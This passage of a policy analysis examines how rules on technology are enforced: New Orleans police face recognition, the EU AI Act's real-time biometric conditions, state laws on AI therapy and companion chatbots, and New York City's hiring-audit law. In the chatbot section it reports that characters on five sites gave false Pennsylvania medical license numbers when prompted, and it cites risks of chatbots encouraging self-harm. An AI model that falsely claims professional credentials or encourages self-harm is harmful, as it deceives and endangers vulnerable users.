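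City officials disagree about whether the alerts broke the law. Williams, who sponsored the 2020 ban and is now the district attorney, compares Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out of the window and calls the police. The comparison is weak in cases where officers asked Lagarde for help. In one case, a detective sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde put the man on the watch list once police had a warrant, and the cameras found him days later. The 2020 ban made this kind of dispute possible because it let the city use face recognition evidence that it had neither requested nor known about.

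The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the app alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised the problem in a review. The Post had begun asking for records two months earlier. But Lagarde's staff kept passing on locations by phone, text and email. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes emails in which officers were still sending photos in November 2025. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, had obtained the emails through records requests. He filed complaints, which the department dismissed on the ground that asking Project NOLA to search wasn't a "use" of face recognition.

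The sponsor of a proposal to legalize live alerts withdrew it in August 2025 after several postponements. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that he wanted more study of the proposal's effects and of a new state law on immigration enforcement. The 2022 limits were therefore still the city's law when Stanley wrote in April 2026.

Outright bans were little better at preventing police from using other agencies to run searches. The Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by quietly asking neighboring forces to run searches for them. Journalists, rather than audits or mandatory reports, uncovered the practice in San Francisco and in both New Orleans episodes. Even under a ban, a search was hard to detect when its only record was in another agency's computer, and reporters needed months of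 requests and interviews to uncover it.

### The EU's conditions for live scanning

The EU wrote its conditions into the prohibition itself, as it did with most of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act forbids police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The definition of real time includes short delays, so police can't avoid the rule by waiting a minute before comparing faces.

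Suppose police want to use the cameras in a railway station to look for a kidnapped girl. They have to go through these steps:

1. **National law.** Their country must have passed a law that permits such use. The Act sets only the outer limits, and a country may allow less or nothing at all.
2. **Purpose.** The use must be strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
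3. **Assessment and registration.** The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, they may register it afterwards.
4. **Authorization.** A court or an independent authority must approve each use and limit the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency the police may start first, but must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
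5. **Use.** The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking. They can't take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a match alone.
6. **Reports.** The police must notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. Those authorities report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on combined figures.

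The fourth step, which New Orleans gave up when its judges objected, gives someone outside the police a reason to examine a search before it happens and creates a record that the police don't control.

Much less has to be reported publicly. Police systems go into a non-public section of the database. The annual figures must include how many requests the courts or authorities decided and with what result, but the Act doesn't expressly require the number of people scanned or falsely matched. The figures also wouldn't include uses for which nobody sought approval, and the council didn't see Project NOLA's alerts for the same reason. If a country hasn't yet appointed its market surveillance authority, only the data protection authority can receive the notices.

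It is also hard to find out which countries permit live scanning. A member state must send its law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish a list, so an outsider has to search each country's laws.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition against people who commit minor offenses, including attending a banned march. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5(1)(h), and attending a march is not among the 16 serious crimes. But the article applies only if the police compare faces live or after a short delay, and protesters can't see when the comparison takes place.

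The Act requires approval within 48 hours for many searches of recorded footage, but this duty is one of the high-risk conditions postponed until December 2027. Until then, the Act treats a search during a march very differently from a search of the footage the next morning, although data protection law covers both.

An arrangement like Project NOLA's might fall under the EU ban, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work done on behalf of the police. Anything Lagarde did at a detective's request would probably count as such work, but an alert he sent unprompted would be harder to classify.

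### Whether records make the practice acceptable

Many critics think no system of oversight would be enough. Marvin Arnold, an organizer with the New Orleans group Eye on Surveillance, argued in 2020 that the software's racial errors came from deep inequities, so waiting for a technical fix was the wrong response. Stanley objects even to perfectly accurate software. He argues that once a city accepts a network that can follow anyone, officials will inevitably use it against immigrants, activists and others they dislike. Keeping logs doesn't resolve this objection, because the cameras scan everyone who passes, however carefully the police record each alert. A log could expose a later abuse, but only if the officials who read it wanted to stop it.

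Kirkpatrick believes police can use live face recognition without general surveillance. She told the Post she favored a system run by the city, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests. Her predecessor, Shaun Ferguson, had called the software one tool among others and said that witnesses shown a photo make the same kinds of mistakes. The best argument for the police position is that a city-run system would be easier to supervise. Officers have kept using face recognition under every rule New Orleans has tried, and a search on a city system would at least leave a record that a defense lawyer or the council could demand. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, complains that he can't get such records from a private group.

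Some evidence suggests that records help with monitoring. In 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, tried live face recognition on a busy street. The ACLU used the state's open records law to obtain the logs, which showed many errors and not one person identified from the police database. The department then admitted that it had stopped using the software months earlier. Politico also used records of the official New Orleans searches to show how seldom they worked.

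But New Orleans already had a legal, logged channel when its officers turned to Lagarde, so having one didn't stop the informal searches. Officers might switch to a faster city system, or they might use both. The logs would also have to identify who ran each search. Wollenweber found that Project NOLA's users shared passwords and accounts, which would make it hard to trace a search to a particular officer.

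Requiring whoever runs a search to report it would help when an officer asks another police force to search for them. The officer has a strong reason to leave the request out of a report, while the force that runs the search has less to hide. Virginia's guide placed the duty this way for agencies within the state. The same rule would not have covered Project NOLA, which is neither a police agency nor a city contractor, unless it also applied to private groups that search on an officer's behalf.

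## Therapy and companion chatbots: a ban in Illinois, conditions in Utah

People usually talk to chatbots about their mental health in private, so regulators see as little of these conversations as outsiders see of police face searches. In 2025, Utah passed a law, effective in May, that allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions, and Illinois passed one, effective in August, that forbids AI therapy.

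### What the laws forbid and allow

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*) bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy provided through "Internet-based artificial intelligence." It exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

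The act completely bans companies from selling a chatbot therapist, since a chatbot can't hold a license, but it lets clinicians use AI under certain conditions. A psychologist may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and prepare therapy notes. If the AI assists with a recorded or transcribed session, the psychologist must first give the client written notice and get consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The psychologist may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans that no professional has approved. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

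Utah's law, HB 452 (Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025)), covers chatbots that hold unscripted, therapist-like conversations and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It sets three main conditions:

- **Disclosure.** The chatbot must tell users that it is an AI before they first use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask.
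- **Data.** The company may not sell or share what users type. It may share health information only in a few cases, for example with a contractor it needs to run the service.
- **Advertising.** The chatbot must label any advertisement, and the company may not use a conversation to choose or tailor one.

The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation.

A chatbot that acts like a therapist might break Utah's older rules against unlicensed practice. The law also gives a company accused of this a defense if it can show that it filed a safety policy with the state, documented its models and training data, and was following the policy at the time. The policy must describe 15 procedures, including how licensed therapists take part in development and how the company responds to acute danger. The company must also test the chatbot before release and regularly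 afterward to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. The defense doesn't cover breaches of the disclosure, data and advertising rules.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) requires a $400 fee and a signed statement that the policy meets the legal requirements to the best of the signer's knowledge. The division warns on the form that a company with an inadequate policy might not qualify for the defense, so the state apparently doesn't judge a policy until someone brings a case. Filing therefore doesn't verify the policy, but it does reduce the work of proving a violation, because the company has to demonstrate that it followed its own policy.

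Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which took effect in July 2025, bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or offering one "specifically programmed" to do so. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, and public schools may not use it to replace a counselor's mental health work.

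The difficulty of checking these rules doesn't depend much on whether they are bans or conditions.

| Rule | State | What someone has to observe | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI sold as a therapist | Illinois, Nevada | The company's advertising and the chatbot's claims | Anyone with an account |
| No AI conducting therapy for a clinician | Illinois, Nevada | What happens inside a practice | A client or colleague |
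| The chatbot discloses that it is an AI | Utah | The opening screen and the answer to one question | Anyone with an account |
| No sale of users' conversations | Utah | Contracts and data transfers | The company, its partners or a whistleblower |
| The company follows its safety policy | Utah | Test records and internal procedures | The company, or an authority that obtains the records |

### Complaints, withdrawals and fines

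Illinois's licensing department may investigate any suspected violation but has no duty to look for one. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* describes enforcement as driven by public complaints. Complaints are a weak way to find harmful conversations, because satisfied users have no reason to complain and users in crisis may be unable to.

No fine under the Illinois act appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and penalties under the Nevada and Utah laws are equally hard to find. The clearest effect in Illinois is that the company behind the therapy app Ash blocked users in the state while it waited for clarity on what the law requires. A ban should work this way when violations are easy to find, because a company that advertises therapy knows that anyone can report it.

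The ban is much less effective against general-purpose chatbots. Someone who loses access to Ash can type the same problem into an ordinary assistant, whose maker doesn't advertise therapy. Nevada's law probably doesn't cover such an assistant, because of the phrase "specifically programmed". Illinois's wording is broader, but the department would have to show that a private conversation amounted to therapy. The ban may therefore move some users from a product built for mental health to a general-purpose one.

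A task force in Pennsylvania's Department of State began searching in February 2026 for chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and the state sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that the news organization Spotlight PA then tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and that characters on five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. A regulator that waits for complaints about such breaches is therefore choosing not to do a fairly easy check.

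Private lawsuits could make up for some of this. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) reports that Tennessee's 2026 law lets people sue over AI advertised as a qualified mental health professional, while the Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws give them no right to sue.

Even a successful case may come too late, since Character.AI's owner was in bankruptcy by October 2026. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general seeking protections for users in any sale. The company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. These records could help an investigator, but a buyer might also want them.

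### Utah's supervised trials

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, studies how people use AI, recommends laws and arranges supervised trials. In a trial, the office and the agency that regulates the field agree to relax one specific rule for one company. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* lists what the company must first show:

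1. It has the technical skill to run the product responsibly.
2. It has enough money to meet its obligations.
3. The likely benefits to consumers outweigh the risks.
4. It has a workable plan to monitor and reduce those risks.
5. The trial is small and short enough to match them.

A first trial can last up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by a year each time. The office audits the company during the trial and can end the agreement at any time.

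The mental health trial involves ElizaChat, an app for teenagers that a Utah company is introducing in stages in school districts. It doesn't offer therapy, but a conversation could stray into it. The agreement, signed in December 2024, gives the company 30 days to correct such lapses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. The app must alert a trusted adult when a pupil seems at high risk, and the company reports regularly to the state. The Utah Office of AI Policy's page, *ElizaChat*, gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how often the app missed a pupil in danger.

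The office has set more exact tests for medical AI. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in trials where AI starts a new treatment, two physicians must first approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter supervision once the physicians and the AI agree at least 95 percent of the time, over hundreds of cases, and the AI has never missed a situation in which it must stop. Later, physicians check at least a tenth of cases each month. Outside auditors and academic health organizations also review the AI's decision logs.

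Under this approach, the state permits more as evidence accumulates, and the company has to help produce that evidence. But each product requires a lot of expert attention from the state, and Utah's medical board has raised concerns about the supervision of the prescribing trials. The approach also works best where a physician can judge each decision. Supportive conversations have no comparable set of right answers to check against, and dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop.

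### Whether capacity explains the difference

Illinois's stated reasons for banning AI therapy don't support the descriptive claim, which implies that the state banned it because it couldn't supervise it, and that Utah had a check that Illinois lacked. According to the state licensing department's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), the act protects patients from unqualified products and protects the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. None of the legislators or officials it quotes mentions a lack of inspectors. At a legislative hearing in 2024, experts warned about training data and treating AI as a cheap substitute for medical care. Another supporter, Barbara Hernandez, compared chatbots to people who pretend to have medical training (*Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill*, Illinois House Democrats,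 2025).

Utah's officials considered a ban. In *Generative AI in Mental Health*, a presentation to legislators, AI office director Boyd (2024) rejected prohibiting the more advanced apps because it would stifle innovation, which might itself harm consumers. Boyd also saw many obstacles to licensing AI directly. He proposed a legal safe harbor for companies that followed clinical best practices, and suggested conditions such as a third-party safety audit and human oversight until safety was established.

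The legislature kept the safe harbor but weakened the checks. HB 452 requires regular objective reviews, which "may include internal or external audits," but doesn't require human oversight of conversations. The ElizaChat trial had run for only five months when the law took effect. Utah therefore permitted these chatbots without first getting the verification its AI office had suggested.

Neither Utah's HB 452 nor the Illinois act provided new money for enforcement. Both states relied on existing agencies, and Utah's licensing division already had a way to pursue unlicensed practice, as Route Fifty's *As AI in mental health evolves* (2024) points out. Comparing the two agencies' investigators and caseloads before 2025 would better test whether monitoring capacity explains the states' different choices, but even if the gap were large, the stated reasons would still need explaining.

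Professional lobbying fits the pattern better. Illinois's department developed its act with the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. The association's Nevada chapter says it "led the charge" for that state's law (NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*). Therapists, psychologists and health workers sponsored a similar California bill, SB 903 (California Legislature's *SB 903*). These groups' motives needn't have been selfish, since clinicians also see the harm that bad treatment does. Utah's AI office consulted hundreds of people, including practitioners, but drew up the proposals itself.

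Lobbying explains California's SB 903 but not its outcome. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026)).

Party politics explains little about why states chose bans or conditions. Illinois's act passed both chambers unanimously under a Democratic governor, a Republican governor signed Nevada's law, and a Democratic governor vetoed California's bill. Reports of deaths may explain why states acted at all, but Utah chose conditions even though Boyd's presentation had already included a suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

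The most plausible explanation for the difference is that each state had a different kind of agency draft its law. A licensing department already forbids unlicensed people to practice, and it can easily extend that rule to software. An office legally required to encourage innovation will look for a way to permit the product. Schwab and colleagues similarly found that a prohibition's form depends on the kind of law it belongs to.

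More states passed bans in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada, although Tennessee's law covers only how companies present their systems. The bans mostly rely on states' authority to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Moen found that Rhode Island had copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word.

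That supports the idea that bans are easy to copy, but simple conditions spread too. Moen counts twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Of the six states Moen examined with laws aimed at AI therapy, only Utah combined permission with a filed safety policy. The resources needed to run a rule may affect its spread more than whether it is a ban.

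### Keeping a product from children until it is safe

Some proposals for protecting children come close to writing the normative claim into law. A presumptive ban bars a company from offering a service to children until the company shows that the service is safe. California's AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges (Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

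Newsom vetoed AB 1064, warning that its restrictions were so broad they might amount to a total ban for minors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that critics also objected that the bill would have made companies and regulators arbiters of fact by requiring factually accurate answers.

Newsom's concern has a statistical basis. No number of harmless conversations can prove that a chatbot is incapable of encouraging self-harm. If a tester runs 10,000 realistic conversations and none goes wrong, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If children hold a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily. A law could instead set a maximum failure rate, or compare the chatbot with a human, as Utah requires safety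 policies to do. Either standard is easier to meet than proof of incapability, but legislators would have to state how much harm they accept.

The most detailed account of what a presumptive ban would demand of a regulator concerns social media. In *Can Regulators Actually Deliver a Presumptive Teen Social Media Ban?*, Bennett (2026) draws on experience as head of international online safety at Ofcom. Supervisors now assume that a company is complying until they have evidence of a breach, and most of the rules concern procedures, such as completing a risk assessment. Under a presumptive ban, supervisors would have to ask whether they were sure that a platform was safe for teenagers.

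The second question requires much more information. A supervisor checking a companion chatbot's crisis protocol can type a suicidal message and see whether a helpline number appears. To certify the chatbot as safe, the supervisor would also need to know how it behaves in the third month of a relationship with a lonely 13-year-old, and whether some groups of children fare worse than others. Most of that evidence is in the company's logs. Bennett thinks certification would be impossible without new tools and techniques.

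Officials would also have a strong incentive to refuse certification. An official who certifies a product that later harms a child may face a scandal, while one who rejects a safe product will probably face little criticism. The presumptive ban could then become an absolute ban in practice, even if some products deserved to pass.

Bennett's remedies include precise safety standards, published decisions and independent assessors, who would share the responsibility. The assessors could reduce officials' excessive caution, though an assessor paid by the company may be too lenient. Utah's trials suggest that officials could also make the first approval small and easy to reverse. An official who lets an app into a few schools, with adults on call, takes a much smaller risk than one who certifies it for every child in the country.

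Governments and campaigners were still debating these ideas in mid-2026. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would exempt a platform from a teen ban if it showed the regulator that it was safe. More than 140 civil society groups asked the European Commission for safety certification of all services accessible to children, which would include companion chatbots.

### The role of age checks

All of these rules depend on the company knowing which users are children. Until a chatbot passes, the age check has to keep children out. If only a restricted version passes, the age check determines who gets that version.

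Suppose a companion service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. An age check that recognizes 90 percent of the children misses 10,000 of them. If it mistakes 5 percent of adults for children, 45,000 adults must prove their age or lose access. They may have to link an identity document to an account that holds their intimate conversations. A company could avoid the check by applying the children's rules to everyone, but adults would then lose lawful uses.

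Character.AI has voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. The attorneys general object that the restrictions are incomplete, that users could circumvent them and that a future owner could reverse them. A legal duty would address the last objection because it would also bind a future owner. But the duty wouldn't stop a teenager from borrowing a parent's account or moving to another site, so a regulator deciding whether to certify a chatbot should compare it with what children would use under a ban that some of them could evade.

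## Hiring software in New York City and what makes outside audits work

Since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect, New York City has relied on auditors paid by the companies they audit. The law forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law is therefore a conditional permission, though it is worded as a prohibition. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

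The city had reasons to avoid a ban. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, published the comments it received on the draft rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The hospital group NYU Langone Health wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted jobs in one year, about 29 per job, and needed data analytics to process them. Another commenter pointed out that when a person skims a CV for ten seconds and rejects it, nobody records the reason. A ban would have moved many decisions to human screening, which is even harder to audit.

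### What the audit measures

The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so men have a ratio of 1.00 and women a ratio of 40/50, or 0.80.

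In federal employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a common reason to look for discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies with the city's law by publishing that figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Auditors calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that the broader groups hide, but some combined groups are small. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an example with 2,571 applicants in which women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979. The only combined group below 0.80 is Native American or Alaska Native women, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that,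 like this one, makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss large disparities among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, even if 18 of the 20 highest scores belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20. Holistic AI, a company that performs these audits, warned the city that unusual score distributions could make the measure misleading.

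New York's audit doesn't cover age or disability. Yet in 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

### How an employer can stay outside the law

The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it. Under DCWP's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

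Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight, the interview 35 percent and references 25 percent, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30 percent and the interview and references 35 percent each, so it doesn't. A candidate who applies to both can't tell which bank needs an audit. To find a breach, an inspector would have to learn how recruiters really use the score, which the banks may not know exactly.

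Employers have interpreted the test in their own favor. *Null Compliance* describes one that published an audit but stated in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that isn't enough to exempt an employer from the law.

The paper recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. It also recommends putting audits in one public repository instead of on each employer's website, where they are posted now. Both changes would make violations easier to find, because an inspector would only need to learn that an employer had the tool and then look for its audit in the repository. A common drawback of blunter rules is that they burden more people than necessary, and this one would burden employers who barely use the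 scores.

### What researchers and the State Comptroller found

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* reports a final count of 18 employers with a published audit (5 percent) and 13 with a notice (3 percent). Eleven had both.

The 95 percent of employers without a published audit didn't necessarily break the law. An employer may use no automated tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may also be unaware of the law, or have paid for an audit and not published it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the employers' websites, even though the first is legal and the last is a violation. The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider can count the employers that published audits but can't tell how many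 of the rest broke the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results also look too good to be representative. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits, only nine were below 0.80. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.60 could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case worth much more.

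The student survey took place only a few months after the law took effect and covered employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates, but a later count also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audit reports up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten.

DCWP could have investigated beyond companies' websites, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to Hoodline (2026), the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. One reason may be that callers couldn't reach it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's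 *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The Comptroller also repeated one of DCWP's few active checks, a review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, and state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has proved the violations, and some companies may account for more than one.

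Even with that caution, the gap is large, and DCWP could have narrowed it without new powers. It had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it did not use the workbook or consult the office. The comparison also understates what the city missed. DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review examined an employer that had posted nothing.

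New York is a counterexample to the descriptive claim. The city allowed employers to use hiring tools under certain conditions, although its regulator, DCWP, had little ability to notice when employers broke those conditions. When challenged, DCWP said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It also disputed that non-compliance was widespread, though it had little way of knowing.

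The law may still have discouraged some use. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools although the city had not enforced the law. One employer in the Cornell study had stopped using them for jobs in New York. An unenforced condition can therefore act as a ban for cautious employers and have no effect on others.

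DCWP's capacity has grown in 2026. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner, and the mayor gave it more money and staff. It also has a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) now advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), and a bill from May would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI.

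More staff should improve the review of published audits, but they will find fewer of the missing audits unless the department searches for them. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools, but declined to set up a process for finding unreported violations. DCWP replied before Levine took over, and he may take a different view.

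### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether outside auditors tell the truth comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with that regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before.

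Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. An auditor who reported a plant's true reading risked losing the client.

The new system made four changes, none of which New York's law includes.

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | New York City |
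|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The employer or the tool's vendor chooses |
| Payment | A fixed fee from a central pool | The employer or vendor pays |
| Re-checks | Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the measurements | The law requires none |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year | None |

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The same auditors often worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants also polluted less, because the regulator could act on the better reports. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change relative to the usual differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the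 reductions.

Because the experiment introduced the changes together, it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, might not get the same result.

Under New York's independence rule, people can't audit a tool if they helped build it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct financial stake in either. The rule evidently doesn't count the audit fee as such a stake, even though the fee caused the trouble in Gujarat. In DCWP's example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor the data. If the vendor leaves out unflattering records from some customers, the auditor may never know.

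The city could adopt most of the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from each employer, assigning auditors from an approved list, and paying a second auditor to recalculate one audit in five from the original applicant records. Rechecking would be harder than at a factory, where an engineer can return to the same chimney and take a new sample, because an auditor of hiring software depends on records that the company holds. The auditor could collect some independent evidence by sending the tool invented applications that differ only in the candidate's apparent race or sex.

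The reforms would not affect employers that never commission an audit. Gujarat's regulator knew which plants needed one, but DCWP has no list of employers that use hiring tools. Assigning auditors at random would therefore improve existing audits without increasing their number. For New York, a clearer rule on which tools need an audit probably matters more than better incentives for auditors.

### What companies learn when no inspector comes

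An employer that has broken Local Law 144 for two years without hearing from DCWP has some evidence that DCWP's capacity to enforce the law is weak. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2026) models this kind of learning, using "audit" to mean an inspection by the regulator. A company in the model doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or is weak and can rarely complete an inspection. A functioning inspector sometimes fails to come, but a weak one fails more often, so each missed inspection makes the company more confident that its inspector is weak.

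To illustrate how fast this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak inspector visits in 5 percent of years and a functioning one, working as hard as it can, visits in 50 percent. The company initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its inspector is weak. Each year without an inspection multiplies the odds that the inspector is weak by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9.

| Missed inspections in a row | Suspicion that the inspector is weak | Expected chance of an inspection next year |
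|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 41% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 47% | 29% |
| 3 | 63% | 22% |

Suppose also that the company gains 1 from an undetected breach and loses 4 if caught, and that an inspection detects a breach 80 percent of the time. If it considers only the coming year, it will comply as long as it puts the chance of an inspection at 1/(0.8 × 5), or 25 percent, or higher. It starts to break the rule after the third missed inspection. A company that also worried about losing future profits would keep complying for longer.

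Nothing about the inspector has changed in those three years. Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap, in which the functioning inspector is making its greatest effort but companies still expect so little enforcement that they don't comply. Willingness to inspect can't restore deterrence if companies doubt the inspector's ability to do it.

A completed inspection can restore it, even when the inspector finds no breach. In the example, one clean inspection after three missed ones cuts the company's suspicion from 63 to about 15 percent and raises the expected chance of another inspection to 43 percent. A regulator that announces only its fines loses this benefit, because other companies never hear about the clean inspections.

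Lukyanov also compares regulators that inspect equally often on average but differ in how bad the worst case is. Suppose the weak inspector comes in 21 percent of years instead of 5, and the functioning one in 46 percent instead of 50. The expected chance of an inspection still starts at 41 percent, but after three years without one it falls to 35 percent instead of 22, so the company in the example would keep complying. A guaranteed minimum number of inspections may therefore deter more than the same budget spent in bursts.

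The paper is theoretical. It shows that a long enough run of missed inspections leads to the trap under certain conditions, not that such a run will occur. In its model, a company that is caught leaves the market, whereas New York would fine an employer and let it carry on. Employers in New York also didn't have to infer that enforcement was weak, since journalists reported the lack of enforcement in 2024 and the Comptroller detailed the department's weaknesses a year later.

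Judging by the model, Levine could change employers' expectations by publishing a list of completed reviews, including those that found no problems. Even a commissioner with no inspectors could issue public warnings like his ("Don't try this in New York City"), but a weak agency would have a harder time producing such a list.

### Who audits the most capable models

A missing audit is easier to notice for the most capable AI models than for hiring software in New York, because only a few well-known companies train such models. The difficulty is getting enough information to audit the models well.

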